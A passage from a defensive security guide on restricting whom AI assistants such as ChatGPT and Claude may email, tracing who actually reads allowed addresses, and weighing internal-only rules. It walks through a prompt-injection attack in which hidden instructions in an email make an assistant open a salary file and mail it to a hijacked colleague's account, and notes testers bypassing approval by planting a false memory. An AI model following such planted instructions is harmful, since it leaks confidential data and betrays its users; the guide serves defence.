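"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another policy overrides it. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review, but doesn't promise that ChatGPT will always ask first. Its *App Security Whitepaper*, however, says that users must confirm external write actions. An administrator who wants to be sure that ChatGPT won't send email without asking can choose "Allow read actions" for the mail app. "Allow all actions" isn't in the standard workspace-wide selector, but an individual app may have it, so administrators need to check each mail app.

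None of these permissions depends on the recipient. OpenAI has a separate feature, parameter constraints, which limits the values a model can put in a tool's fields. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* gives the example of an Enterprise administrator restricting the To field of an email action to approved domains. The same feature can limit who receives shared Google Drive files. OpenAI describes the enforcement as deterministic, meaning it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The model also receives the limit in advance, so it can explain the problem to the user instead of trying a forbidden call.

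Of these vendors' controls, this one comes closest to the allowlist in Dana's wrapper, but OpenAI's example has two possible gaps. It constrains only the To field, so an administrator would need to apply the same constraint to Cc, Bcc, and any separate reply and forward actions. The domain also has to match exactly. OpenAI's example for another app uses a text pattern that fixes only the start of a value, and an email pattern that left the end open would have the same flaw as the one in Conseca's example.

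OpenAI's current help page for administrators covers the other controls in detail but doesn't mention parameter constraints, so an administrator may have to ask OpenAI how to set them up.

#### Workspace agents

ChatGPT's workspace agents are assistants that a team builds and shares. They can run on a schedule, in Slack or when another program starts them. The permissions above apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while an agent follows the settings its builder chose. So when an administrator selects "Always ask" for conversations, the workspace's agents may still act without asking.

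By default, an agent asks before every write action. For some apps, its builder can change this to "Never ask" or set a different rule for each action. The builder can also limit recipients with an action constraint, for which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* gives these steps:

1. Open the agent in the builder and go to the connected app.
2. In the Safety section, select "Add constraint".
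3. Describe the limit in ordinary language, for example that the agent may email only people at example.com.
4. Select "Generate", and ChatGPT turns the description into a rule.
5. Review the rule, then select "Update".

The review matters because a vague description could produce a rule that covers only new messages or only the To field. A constraint also limits only what the agent asks an app to do, so if a builder bans searches for the word "confidential", the agent can still receive an email containing that word through another search.

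Because builders set these constraints, an administrator can't assume that every agent has one. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) distinguishes them from parameter constraints, which administrators can apply to the whole workspace. It makes sense for administrators to set the organisation's outer limit with parameter constraints and let builders narrow it. According to the overview, which covers Enterprise and Edu, the Compliance API gives administrators each agent's full configuration and a log of every change. They can use these to find agents that send email with no constraint or with approval turned off.

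Ordinary users can also set up tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can trigger one. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that such a task pauses if an action needs approval. The pause protects the user only if the app's permission requires approval for sending.

#### Domain settings that don't limit recipients

Two other ChatGPT settings contain a list of company domains and are easy to mistake for recipient restrictions. Both control which accounts people can connect:

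- **Manage domains** limits which email accounts members can connect to an app. If the list contains only example.com, Dana can connect her work mailbox but not her private one. An empty list allows every domain.
- **The verified-domain restriction** stops people from connecting a company account to a ChatGPT workspace outside the company. OpenAI turns it on for Enterprise customers who ask.

With both settings on, ChatGPT could still write from Dana's work mailbox to any address. OpenAI's whitepaper confusingly describes Manage domains as restricting "external calls to approved domains", but the help page, which OpenAI updated in December 2026, says clearly that the setting concerns account domains. An administrator can check this by adding only example.com to the list and sending a harmless message to an outside test address.

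Anthropic has a similar setting for Claude, described in *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise*. The setting keeps people from connecting company accounts to a Claude account outside the organisation. It doesn't limit whom Claude writes to either.

### Claude

Claude's Gmail connector can send, reply to and forward email, though 9to5Google reports that this requires a paid plan. By default, Claude asks the user before each of these actions. In Auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

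On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can restrict connector actions for all users. Anthropic says the settings are in each connector's Tools tab, under Organization settings > Connectors. The owner can set each action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and users can't override the choice. "Needs approval" also applies in Auto mode, so it is the minimum restriction for an organisation that lets Claude send mail. The Calendar and Drive connectors can invite people to meetings and share files, so they need the same restriction.

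On Enterprise plans, administrators can set further limits for custom roles, and Claude applies whichever limit is stricter. Owners should test the limits with a member's account, because their own accounts may not show what a member with a custom role sees.

Anthropic documents no setting that limits these actions to particular recipients. An organisation that needs such a limit can block the Gmail connector's sending actions and build a custom connector with its own send tool, inside which the wrapper described earlier would check every recipient. Anthropic's servers must be able to reach a custom connector over the internet, so the organisation also has to secure it against other callers.

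### Slack and Agentforce

For chat messages, a list of channels takes the place of a recipient list. A builder who adds a ChatGPT workspace agent to Slack chooses a channel for it and whether it answers every message there or only those that mention it. OpenAI advises using a trusted channel that contains only company employees, because anyone in the channel may be able to make the agent act through its shared accounts. If the agent also has a Slack app as a tool, the builder should restrict that app separately, since the choice of channel may not limit where the app can post.

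Since September 2026, Enterprise customers have also been able to mention @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), it works in channels where the organisation has enabled it, and everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies. A guest in the channel would therefore see whatever ChatGPT retrieves for an employee. Claude also has a Slack connector, and owners can block its actions or require approval, as they can for Gmail.

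These limits come from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unconfirmed whether Slack has its own setting for where an assistant may post, or whether Salesforce lets administrators limit whom Agentforce can email. The allowlist that PipeLeak bypassed covered only web addresses. It is safer for administrators to assume that Agentforce can write to anyone until Salesforce identifies a recipient setting and a test message to an outside address fails.

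### The settings compared

| Product and setting | Default | What counts as external | Available actions | Plan or licence | Can it limit recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Studio approvals | Ask | Anyone outside the organisation | Ask or allow | Business, most Enterprise and Education editions | No, but it asks before external sharing |
| Google Studio DLP | No rule until an administrator writes one | Anyone in a different Workspace customer account | Block, ask or log | Frontline Standard and Plus, Enterprise Standard and Plus, Enterprise Essentials Plus, most Education editions | Yes, to internal recipients |
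| Microsoft Copilot Chat sending | On; the user presses Send | Depends on existing Exchange and DLP rules | Depends on the same rules | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Only through rules that also cover the user's own mail |
| Copilot Studio data policies | New connectors go into the policy's default group | No definition for recipients | Block a connector and, for some, single actions | No specific licence listed; needs an administrator role | No |
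| ChatGPT app controls | Low-risk actions run without asking; sending may need approval | No definition | Turn off, ask or allow | Business, Enterprise, Edu | No |
| ChatGPT parameter constraints | None until an administrator adds one | Any domain not on the list | Block | Enterprise; also listed for Edu | Yes, by domain |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Ask before write actions; no constraint | Any domain the builder's rule excludes | Block, ask or allow | Business, Enterprise, Edu | Yes, separately for each agent |
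| Claude connectors | Ask, except in Auto mode | No definition | Block, ask or allow | Team or Enterprise for organisation-wide limits | No documented setting |
| Slack's own settings | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; the known allowlist covers web addresses |

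## Tracing who reads mail sent to an allowed address

Most recipient limits described so far check an address against a list or a domain, which can't show who reads the mail. An internal-only rule at example.com allows mail to any address on that domain, whether it belongs to one person, a group with an outside member, or a help desk whose tickets customers can read.

To find the effective audience of an address, an administrator can trace it like this:

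1. Write down the allowed address.
2. Add every person who can open its mail, and every address or system that its mail goes on to. This covers forwarding, delegates, shared access, group members and connected systems such as help desks.
3. Do the same for each new entry.
4. Stop when a full pass adds nothing.

The people on the finished list are the effective audience. If *A* is the set of allowed addresses, *E*(*a*) is the effective audience of address *a*, and *O* is the set of outsiders, the allowlist keeps mailed data in only if

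*E*(*a*) ∩ *O* = ∅ for every *a* in *A*

No allowed address may have an outsider among its readers. An outsider is anyone the organisation hasn't approved to read the assistant's mail. Dana's accountant has been approved, so isn't an outsider. The whole list fails if even one address breaks this rule.

The permitted-readers rule has the same weakness if it covers only the recipients named on the message. Lee is allowed to read the salary file, so the rule lets the assistant send it to Lee. If a colleague, Sam, handles Lee's inbox, Sam can read the salaries too. To prevent this, the software would have to compare the file's permitted readers with Lee's effective audience.

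### Why a recipient check misses the second hop

Suppose the assistant writes to an old project mailbox at example.com that forwards to a former employee's private address. The wrapper allows the message because the mailbox is an approved internal address. Microsoft's *Some messages aren't routed through the on-premises organization* explains that Exchange delivers the original to the mailbox and sends an exact copy to the outside recipient. Mail to a distribution group with an outside member leaves the organization in a similar way.

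The send tool has finished by then, so neither the wrapper nor a runtime check examines the forwarded copy. The mail server handles the copy, but a rule that looks for the assistant as the sender may miss it. According to michev.info's *How to configure forwarding for a Microsoft 365 Group*, when a group's own rule forwards a message, Exchange attributes the copy to the group. The Exchange rule suggested earlier for Dana's company blocks mail from the assistant's mailbox to outside addresses, so it probably wouldn't apply to that copy. The company also needs a control on forwarding.

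### Forwarding rules and mailbox settings

In Exchange, a user can forward mail with an inbox rule, with a rule attached to an out-of-office reply, or by entering a forwarding address in Outlook on the web. An administrator can also set a forwarding address for someone else's mailbox. Microsoft's *All you need to know about automatic email forwarding in Exchange Online* (2021) notes that an out-of-office rule forwards every message while the reply is on, even though Exchange sends each correspondent only one automatic reply.

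Exchange Online now blocks all of these methods by default when the destination is outside the organisation. The setting is in the outbound spam policy and can be On, Off or "Automatic - System-controlled", which is the default. Automatic originally allowed forwarding, but Microsoft gradually changed it and now treats it as Off for every customer. In a forum thread that ExMSW4319 (2020) started about the change, a consultant wrote that some clients hadn't known about forwarding in their organisations and couldn't find a business reason for it.

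The block stops the forwarded copy but leaves the rule in place, so the rule could take effect if an administrator later turned forwarding on. Exchange normally sends a rejection notice with the code 5.7.520 to the original sender, in this case the assistant. Searching the assistant's mailbox for that code can therefore reveal allowed addresses set to forward mail outside. The search won't find forwarding by a Microsoft 365 Group's own rule, because Exchange deletes those notices automatically.

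Administrators have two other ways to block forwarding. A remote domain setting controls which outside domains mailboxes may forward to, and a mail flow rule can reject messages of the auto-forward type. Microsoft compares the three controls:

| Forwarding method | Outbound policy | Remote domain setting | Mail flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox rule | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Out-of-office rule | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
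| Forwarding address set by the user | Blocks | Blocks | Misses |
| Forwarding address set by an administrator | Blocks | Blocks | Misses |
| Power Automate flow | Misses | Misses | Blocks, if it checks the flow's header |

A mail flow rule misses forwarding addresses because Exchange gives those copies the same message type as ordinary mail.

If one control allows forwarding and another blocks it, forwarding is typically blocked. In a reply to Maxwell's *Question on Forwarding* (2026), a Microsoft support moderator says that forwarding must be allowed by both the outbound policy, which controls who may forward, and the remote domain setting, which controls where they may forward to.

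This makes exceptions risky. One administrator in the forum discussion of *Microsoft Clamps Down on Automatic Mail Forwarding in Exchange Online* wanted to let a colleague forward tender emails only to certain Teams channels. The outbound policy could be applied to just that colleague, but it couldn't restrict where the emails went. In this situation, an administrator has to set the policy to On for that person and limit the destinations in other settings. If the default remote domain, which covers every domain without its own entry, still allows forwarding, the person can forward to any outside address.

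The default block also has no effect on forwarding between internal users, so a message can pass through several mailboxes before it reaches one that an outsider reads. It is less clear whether the block applies to mail flow rules that redirect messages. ExMSW4319 understood the default to exempt them, but according to michev.info, none of the forwarding methods it describes, including mail flow rules, gets around the external controls. The safer course is to delete every mail flow rule that redirects mail to outside domains, as instructed in Tenable's *6.2.1 (L1) Ensure all forms of mail forwarding are blocked and/or disabled*, an item from a widely used security checklist.

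Google Workspace, by contrast, lets users forward mail to any address by default, according to Google's *Let users automatically forward their own Gmail emails*. Administrators can turn forwarding off or limit it to internal addresses. Google sends a verification link to the forwarding address, which proves that someone reads mail there but not that they work for the organisation. According to Google, administrators can also redirect a person's mail through a separate setting called address maps, so a trace has to check both settings.

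### Automated flows

A colleague can also build a Power Automate flow that copies each new message to a private account. Petri's *How to Block Email Forwarding in Exchange Online* describes a test in which a flow watched a mail folder and sent its contents to an outside address. The copies looked like ordinary messages in Exchange's message trace. The audit log recorded only that the user had created a flow with a generic type of connection.

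That test came before Microsoft added the identifying headers described earlier. In a November 2026 update, Office 365 for IT Pros confirms that a mail flow rule can still use these headers, and that organisations need the rule as well as the default forwarding block. The rule can miss mail sent through other services, as well as data that a flow sends through a custom connector or a web request. In a trace, any flow that reads a mailbox therefore counts as a reader, and the administrator has to find out where it sends what it reads.

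### Shared mailboxes and delegates

Shared mailboxes in Exchange are easier to trace. According to Microsoft's *About shared mailboxes*, only people inside the organisation can use one, and it supports at most 25 users. But a shared mailbox can forward its mail, and each one has an underlying user account. Microsoft tells administrators to keep sign-in to that account blocked. If they don't, someone who obtains its password could read the mail without appearing on the list of members.

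Teams sometimes replace a shared mailbox with a group, which Microsoft recommends for organisations that want to give outsiders access. If the team keeps the same address, more people may be able to read mail sent to it, even though the allowlist has not changed.

Gmail delegates, who can read and send mail from someone else's account, must belong to the same organisation as the account's owner. According to Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*, a whole group can be a delegate. If a manager delegates their account to the sales department's group, the entire department may be able to read mail sent to the manager's allowed address, and anyone who joins the group later may get access too.

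### Groups, contacts and chat channels

An outsider can be a full member of an internal group. In Microsoft 365 Groups, any group owner can add a guest once an administrator has turned on guest access. According to Microsoft, the guest can use any email address and by default receives every group message and calendar invitation in their own inbox. The default block on external forwarding isn't designed for this case, because the guest receives the mail as a member.

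Google's default settings for groups are stricter about outsiders but more open inside the company. In a 2024 version of the settings, group owners can't add external members by default, and everyone in the organisation can view a group's conversations. With those defaults, an attacker who took over any employee's account could read mail sent to a small finance group. Administrators can also let owners open conversations to anyone on the internet. Even when groups are private, external members, where the organisation allows them, can still read conversations by email, according to Google's *Set organization-wide policies for using groups*.

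Groups also cause the gaps described earlier in two of Google's controls, Restrict delivery and Studio's DLP. Google doesn't explain how posting to a group could get around Restrict delivery, but the setting probably checks the group's address and not its members.

Microsoft's *Create and manage contacts* describes mail contacts as entries in a company's address book for people outside the company. An administrator who builds an allowlist by exporting the address book will therefore approve outsiders. A contact can also belong to a distribution group, and such groups can contain other groups, so tracing who receives the mail requires checking the members of each one. Exchange also has "mail users", whose addresses are in the organisation's domain but whose mail may go to a mailbox elsewhere. An internal-only rule would allow those addresses.

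Chat channels can have email addresses too. A message sent to a Teams channel's address becomes a post that everyone in the channel can read, including guests. Administrators control contact with outsiders in Google Chat through a separate setting, so restricting email doesn't restrict chat.

### Help desks and the Ticket Trick

A help-desk address may be the riskiest entry on an allowlist because it exists to share messages with customers. In 2017, De Ceukelaire showed how outsiders could use a method he called "Ticket Trick" to read mail sent to addresses at a company's own domain.

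SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* describes how he used it against GitLab, a service that hosts software projects:

1. GitLab gave each user a unique address at gitlab.com. Any message sent there appeared as an issue in that user's project.
2. De Ceukelaire used his address to sign up for GitLab's internal Slack workspace, which accepted anyone with a gitlab.com address.
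3. Slack sent a verification link to the address.
4. The link appeared in his project's list of issues. He opened it and joined the company's internal channels.

The Next Web (2017) reported that GitLab responded by making its Slack workspace invite-only. Like the Slack sign-up page, a rule limiting an assistant to internal recipients would have wrongly accepted De Ceukelaire's address because its domain was gitlab.com.

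The more common version used addresses such as support@company.com. Many help desks let people register on a support portal with an unverified email address and then showed them every ticket created from that address. If Dana's assistant emails such a help desk, an attacker who registers on the portal with the assistant's address can read the ticket. De Ceukelaire didn't test AI assistants, but this attack would need only the weakness he found.

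Verifying addresses on the portal doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2024, a 15-year-old bug hunter called Daniel described how he joined other people's tickets at companies that used Zendesk, a widely used help-desk service. He forged an email from the person who opened the ticket, sent it to the ticket's numbered address and copied himself. Zendesk then added him to the ticket and let him read its full history. He needed to know the original sender's address and guess the ticket number, which was easier to guess because Zendesk numbered tickets in sequence.

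Zendesk first rejected his report because the attack relied on forged email, then confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024. The fix strengthened spam filtering and held back certain types of message, but Zendesk was still working on better sender authentication. Many affected companies protected themselves sooner by turning off the feature that adds people in Cc to tickets. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that criminals were flooding inboxes through Zendesk customers that let people open tickets without authentication. That abuse didn't expose existing tickets, but it suggests many organisations still leave their help desks loosely configured.

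### Six addresses and their readers

Suppose Dana's allowlist has grown to six addresses:

- **Lee:** an ordinary mailbox. Sam is Lee's delegate.
- **Finance group:** a Microsoft 365 Group containing Dana, Lee, Omar and a guest called Nina, whose work as an auditor ended last year. All four get the group's mail in their own inboxes. Omar has a flow that copies his mail to a private Gmail account.
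- **Invoices:** a shared mailbox that Lee and Omar use. It forwards everything to the finance group.
- **Month-end channel:** a Teams channel with the same four members as the finance group.
- **Support:** a mailbox that forwards to a help-desk company. Ana and Ben answer the tickets, and the customer portal doesn't verify email addresses.
- **Accountant:** Pat, who works at an outside firm.

The first three addresses and the support address are at example.com. The company has approved Pat and the help-desk company, so neither counts as an outsider.

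| Allowed address | Who can read the message | Outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Lee, Sam | None | Passes |
| Finance group | Dana, Lee, Sam, Omar, Nina, anyone with access to Omar's private account | Nina, others with access to the private account | Fails |
| Invoices | The same people as the finance group | The same outsiders | Fails |
| Month-end channel | Dana, Lee, Omar, Nina | Nina | Fails |
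| Support | Ana, Ben, the help-desk company, anyone who registers with the assistant's address | Anyone who registers with that address | Fails |
| Accountant | Pat, anyone else with access to Pat's mail | Unknown | Can't confirm |

An internal-only rule would allow all four addresses at example.com, although three of them fail. Mail to the invoices address goes to the finance group, then to Omar, and then through his flow to the private Gmail account. Exchange's default block won't reliably stop it, because the invoices mailbox forwards to an internal address, Nina receives the mail as a group member, and the policy doesn't cover the flow. The support mailbox does forward outside, but an administrator had to exempt it from the block so that the help desk would work. Help-desk companies ask for this set-up. Help Scout's *Auto-Forward From a Microsoft 365 Shared Mailbox*, for example, guides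 administrators through it.

If the company removed Nina from the group and its team and deleted Omar's flow, the finance, invoices and month-end addresses would be safe. The company could then take the support address off the assistant's list, and Dana could still write to the help desk herself.

### Finding and closing unsafe paths

In Exchange Online, these commands show most of the next hops for a mailbox and a group, followed by the organisation's forwarding settings:

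```
# Type of address, and any outside address behind it
Get-Recipient invoices@example.com | fl RecipientTypeDetails, ExternalEmailAddress

# Forwarding address, inbox rules and people with full access
Get-Mailbox invoices@example.com | fl *forw*
Get-InboxRule -Mailbox invoices@example.com |
    fl Name, ForwardTo, ForwardAsAttachmentTo, RedirectTo
Get-MailboxPermission invoices@example.com | ft User, AccessRights

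# Members and forwarding address of a Microsoft 365 Group
Get-UnifiedGroupLinks finance@example.com -LinkType Members |
    ft Name, PrimarySmtpAddress
Get-Mailbox finance@example.com -GroupMailbox | fl *forw*

# Organisation-wide forwarding settings
Get-HostedOutboundSpamFilterPolicy | fl Name, AutoForwardingMode
Get-RemoteDomain | ft DomainName, AutoForwardEnabled
```

The administrator repeats the address-level commands for every new address they reveal. A user can also share a single folder, which appears under `Get-MailboxFolderPermission` instead. The other paths need separate checks:

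| Path | How to find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange forwarding | The commands above and the "Auto forwarded messages" report | Remove the forwarding, and set every outbound policy to Off unless it has a documented exception |
| Gmail forwarding | The user's settings, address maps and Email Log Search | Turn it off or allow only internal addresses |
| Power Automate flow | A mail flow rule that logs outside mail with the flow header, plus a review of flows that use other services | Delete the flow, then change the rule to reject such mail |
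| Redirecting mail flow rule | Every rule that redirects mail or adds recipients | Delete it or change its destination |
| Shared mailbox or delegate | The list of people and groups with access | Remove anyone who doesn't need it, and block direct sign-in to the shared mailbox |
| Group with an outside member | The member list, including any nested groups | Remove the outsider, or make a separate internal group for the assistant |
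| Google group open to too many readers | The group's "who can view conversations" setting | Limit it to members, and remove external members |
| Mail contact or mail user | The outside address behind the entry | Take it off the list unless the company has approved that person |
| Chat channel with guests | The channel's members | Use a channel that excludes guests |
| Help desk | A test registration with an unverified address, and the ticket's Cc settings | Take it off the list, or require verified accounts and turn off Cc |

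For an outside address such as Pat's, the company can only ask the accountant's firm how it handles mail. Encrypting the message adds protection. Petri recommends sensitivity labels that let only authorised people open it, so an outsider who gets a forwarded copy can't read it. Microsoft says that guests in a group can't view messages protected by its rights-management system. Encryption can therefore help even when nobody has found the unsafe path. Software outside the model should apply the label, because a hijacked assistant could leave it off. The administrator should test encryption with each shared mailbox on the list, since it can lock out some of the people who are supposed to read the mail.

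## When an attacker controls an internal account

A trace finds forwarding, guests and delegates because the mail system records them, but it can't detect an intruder who signs in as the mailbox's owner or an employee who intends to misuse mail they receive. An attacker can therefore be reading the mail sent to an allowed address even when that address passes every check.

The attacker may hold only a minor account. Suppose someone has stolen the sign-in of Max, who works in the warehouse at Dana's company. Max can't open the salary file, but Dana can, and so can her assistant. If the assistant follows an internal-only rule, the attack goes like this:

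1. The attacker emails Dana from Max's account and includes hidden instructions.
2. Dana asks her assistant to summarize her new mail. The assistant reads the instructions and follows them.
3. The assistant opens the salary file with Dana's access.
4. It emails the contents to Max. The rule allows this because Max's address is at example.com.
5. The attacker reads the message in Max's mailbox.

Without signing in as Dana, Lee or Priya, the attacker now has a file that only those three are allowed to read. Max could do the same from his own account if he were dishonest.

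DMARC checks, replies-only rules and rules against outside email fail here too, because a genuine internal account sent the first message. An exact-address allowlist blocks step 4 unless Max is on it.

### What the assistant adds

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security experts worry about how much that is. An attacker who controls Max's mailbox could use Dana's assistant to get anything that Dana can open and Max can't. If the company had mistakenly shared the salary file with all staff, the attacker could open it as Max without the assistant.

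The permitted-readers rule would stop this attack because Max isn't permitted to read the file. It would still let the assistant send the file to Lee, but an attacker who controlled Lee's whole account could usually open the file directly. Sending it to Lee would help an attacker only if they could read Lee's mail, for example through a forwarding rule, but not Lee's files.

Without an assistant, the attacker would probably try to take over Dana's account too, which is hard to do by ordinary phishing. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied phishing emails that criminals sent from employees' hijacked accounts in 2018 and estimated a median of one newly hijacked account per 542 colleagues targeted. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' attack on assistants succeeded in nearly three-quarters of trials.

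The comparison is rough because the phishing figure comes from real attacks, most of them crude mass mailings, while the assistant figure comes from a laboratory. Phishing has also become more effective since 2018. Microsoft (2025) reports that people clicked on 54% of AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% of standard ones. Even so, an attacker who wants a particular person's files may well find that person's assistant easier to fool than the person.

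Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of the whole attack that sends the data to a colleague's mailbox. ShareLeak and ReLeak both sent data outside the organisation. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the researchers behind ReLeak knew of no real attacks that had used it. But the five steps require no new technique, because the assistant only has to write to a different address.

### How the length of the list changes the odds

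An internal-only rule allows mail to far more people than a short allowlist does, and any one of them may have lost control of their account. Suppose an attacker controls each mailbox with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each mailbox is then safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* mailboxes on a list are safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the attacker controls at least one is

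1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The rates below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Allowed mailboxes | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2,000 (a whole domain) | 18.1% | 86.5% | Over 99.9% |

If each mailbox has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, a list of five addresses has about a 0.5% chance of including a compromised one, and a domain of 2,000 mailboxes has an 86.5% chance.

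The length of the list matters this much only because the attacker chooses the recipient. If the assistant accidentally sent a confidential file to a random colleague on the list, the chance of an intruder reading it would be 0.1% for either list. But an attacker knows which mailbox they control and needs only that one to be on the list.

A second calculation fits Max's case better, because the attacker already has a mailbox. If that mailbox is equally likely to be any of the 2,000, the chance that it is an allowed recipient is 0.25% (5 in 2,000) with a list of five colleagues and 100% under an internal-only rule.

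### Where independence fails

Attackers use one hijacked account to reach the next, so account takeovers aren't independent. Ho and colleagues found 17 hijacked accounts that had led to the takeover of at least 23 others. Proofpoint's *Mailbox rules in O365* describes an attacker who took over an accounting specialist's mailbox and used it to phish 45 colleagues. One of them was the chief executive's assistant, whose account the attacker then used to attempt payroll fraud. Microsoft describes a campaign against energy companies in which attackers used hijacked accounts to phish many people inside and outside the victims' organisations.

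Attackers can also compromise several accounts through the same weakness. Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit that criminals can rent, gets past multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. According to Microsoft, the kit let attackers compromise accounts at scale. If every employee at Dana's company uses the same weak form of MFA, one phishing campaign could compromise several of their accounts.

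Clustering like this means that 86.5% is too high, because at the same average rate, more organisations will have no compromised accounts and a few will have many. In the extreme case, where an attacker has either every mailbox or none, the chance is 0.1% however long the list is.

But clustering also makes the 0.25% too low. The people on Dana's list work with her and with each other, and 44 of the 154 hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues studied sent phishing to at least a third of their recent contacts. So an intruder who controls one finance mailbox is more likely than average to get into another. Attackers who want money also have more reason to target finance staff than warehouse staff.

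An internal-only rule also allows messages to accounts nobody uses. Proofpoint found that attackers who target universities go after the accounts of former students and retired staff, which often lack MFA and have no owner to notice anything odd. A short list of approved recipients need not include these accounts.

### What the real rate might be

No recent public figure gives the share of business mailboxes that attackers control, so an administrator can't simply replace the invented 0.1% with a measured rate.

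The study by Ho and colleagues comes closest, but it is old. The researchers examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018, and found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent phishing emails. The organisations had 228,019 mailboxes in total, so the rate was about 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives about 0.3% for five mailboxes and 74% for 2,000.

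That estimate could be wrong in either direction:

- The researchers chose 23 of the organisations because they had already reported such phishing, which pushes the rate up.
- They counted only accounts that sent phishing. An intruder who quietly read mail, as Max's would, wouldn't appear.
- For 40 of the organisations, the data covered only the last four months.
- The total counts every hijacking during the study. The share of accounts under an attacker's control on any given day was lower.

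Of the 69 organisations the researchers picked at random, 10 had at least one hijacked account that sent phishing emails. Across the whole study, 33 organisations were affected, and 20 of them had two or more such accounts.

Recent surveys suggest that break-ins are common. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders about breaches involving stolen or misused identities in the past year. Sophos reports that 71% of organisations had at least one such breach and about 55% had two or more. Affected organisations had three on average. These figures are self-reported, cover more than mailboxes, and come from a company that sells protection against such breaches.

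The length of each break-in matters as much as the number of break-ins. If an organisation had three a year and each gave an attacker control of a mailbox for a week, an attacker would have access for about 6% of the year. If each lasted two months, an attacker would have access for half the year. A patient intruder would have many chances to use an assistant that runs every day.

Microsoft's figures show that account takeover does a lot of damage, but not how many accounts are affected. Business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business account for fraud or data theft, made up only 2% of the threats in Microsoft's 2025 report but was the outcome of 21% of attacks, ahead of ransomware at 16%. The 2026 edition (Microsoft, 2026) counts 31 million identity risk detections a day, though a detection is a warning sign and may not mean that anyone got in. Microsoft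 reported a campaign in April 2026 that targeted more than 35,000 users at 13,000 organisations, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft* points out that the company didn't disclose how many accounts the attackers compromised.

#### Malicious mailbox rules

Proofpoint found that about 10% of the accounts attackers compromised in the last quarter of 2025 had a malicious mailbox rule soon afterwards. The fastest appeared about five seconds after the takeover. Proofpoint gives no sample size, and the figure covers only accounts already compromised, so it can't serve as *p*.

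An administrator who searched only for new mailbox rules would miss most intruders.

The most common malicious rules delete mail or move it to a folder that people rarely open, such as Archive. Forwarding rules are also dangerous, but a rule that hides mail suits Max's intruder better. It moves the assistant's message straight to the folder, where the intruder can read it without the real Max finding out that Dana's assistant sent him the salaries. This works even when forwarding to outside addresses is blocked.

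ThreatRoundup's *A Rule Named ‘a’* (2026) summarizes the security company Reco's investigation of eight account takeovers at one organisation in October and November 2026. In every account, the attacker created a rule that hid all incoming mail, in one case 48 seconds after signing in. None of the rules forwarded mail. From one of the accounts, the attacker shared SharePoint files 355 times in under three minutes.

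### Is an internal-only rule still worth having?

The argument for the rule is that it stops most potential attackers. A stranger who can only email Dana must first get into a company account, which takes effort and may fail.

Breaking into an internal account also leaves evidence that the company controls. Its logs may show an unfamiliar device signing in as Max, a new mailbox rule, and a message from Dana's assistant to a warehouse worker it had never written to before. The stolen data sits in a mailbox the company can search, so investigators can work out what leaked, and they may be able to delete the message before the intruder opens it. If the assistant had sent the data to an outside address, the company could not search or delete the thief's copy.

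The case against the rule is that it gives almost no protection against an attacker who controls an internal account, which the Sophos survey suggests is common, or against a dishonest employee, who already has one. The evidence helps only if people look at it in time. Ho and colleagues describe an attacker who deleted every trace of their phishing from the victim's mailbox, and Reco's attacker worked within minutes. An intruder can also copy the salaries out of Max's mailbox by any route that Max's account allows, since the restriction covers only the assistant.

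Each argument is right about a different attacker. The rule is worth having as an outer limit because strangers are by far the largest group who can send text to the assistant. But an administrator deciding whether to give the assistant access to the salary file should assume that the rule won't keep the file from anyone with an account at the company. A short allowlist protects against strangers just as well and would also stop Max's intruder.

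### Controls for an intruder who is already inside

The controls differ in whether they also work against a dishonest employee:

| Control | An intruder has Max's account | Max is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-address allowlist without Max | Blocks the message | Blocks the message |
| Permitted-readers rule | Blocks the message | Blocks the message |
| Assistant has no access to the salary file | Leaves nothing to send | Leaves nothing to send |
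| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Makes the takeover much harder | No effect |
| Alerts on sign-ins and mailbox rules | May reveal the intruder | Unlikely to help |
| Dana approves each message | Works only if she wonders why Max needs it | Works only if she wonders why Max needs it |

Restricting what the assistant can read is the most dependable of these because it works no matter who receives the message. Microsoft (2026) recommends that organisations reduce oversharing and consider how sensitive data is when giving AI systems access to it. Dana's assistant could work without the salary file on most days, and she could open the file herself when she needed it.

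Approval is weaker here than against an outside address, because Dana would see a colleague's name in the recipient line, which looks normal. In tests by Microsoft's attack team, people sometimes ignored approval prompts (Microsoft, 2026). In other cases, the testers bypassed the prompt by planting a false policy in an assistant's memory.

#### Keeping intruders out

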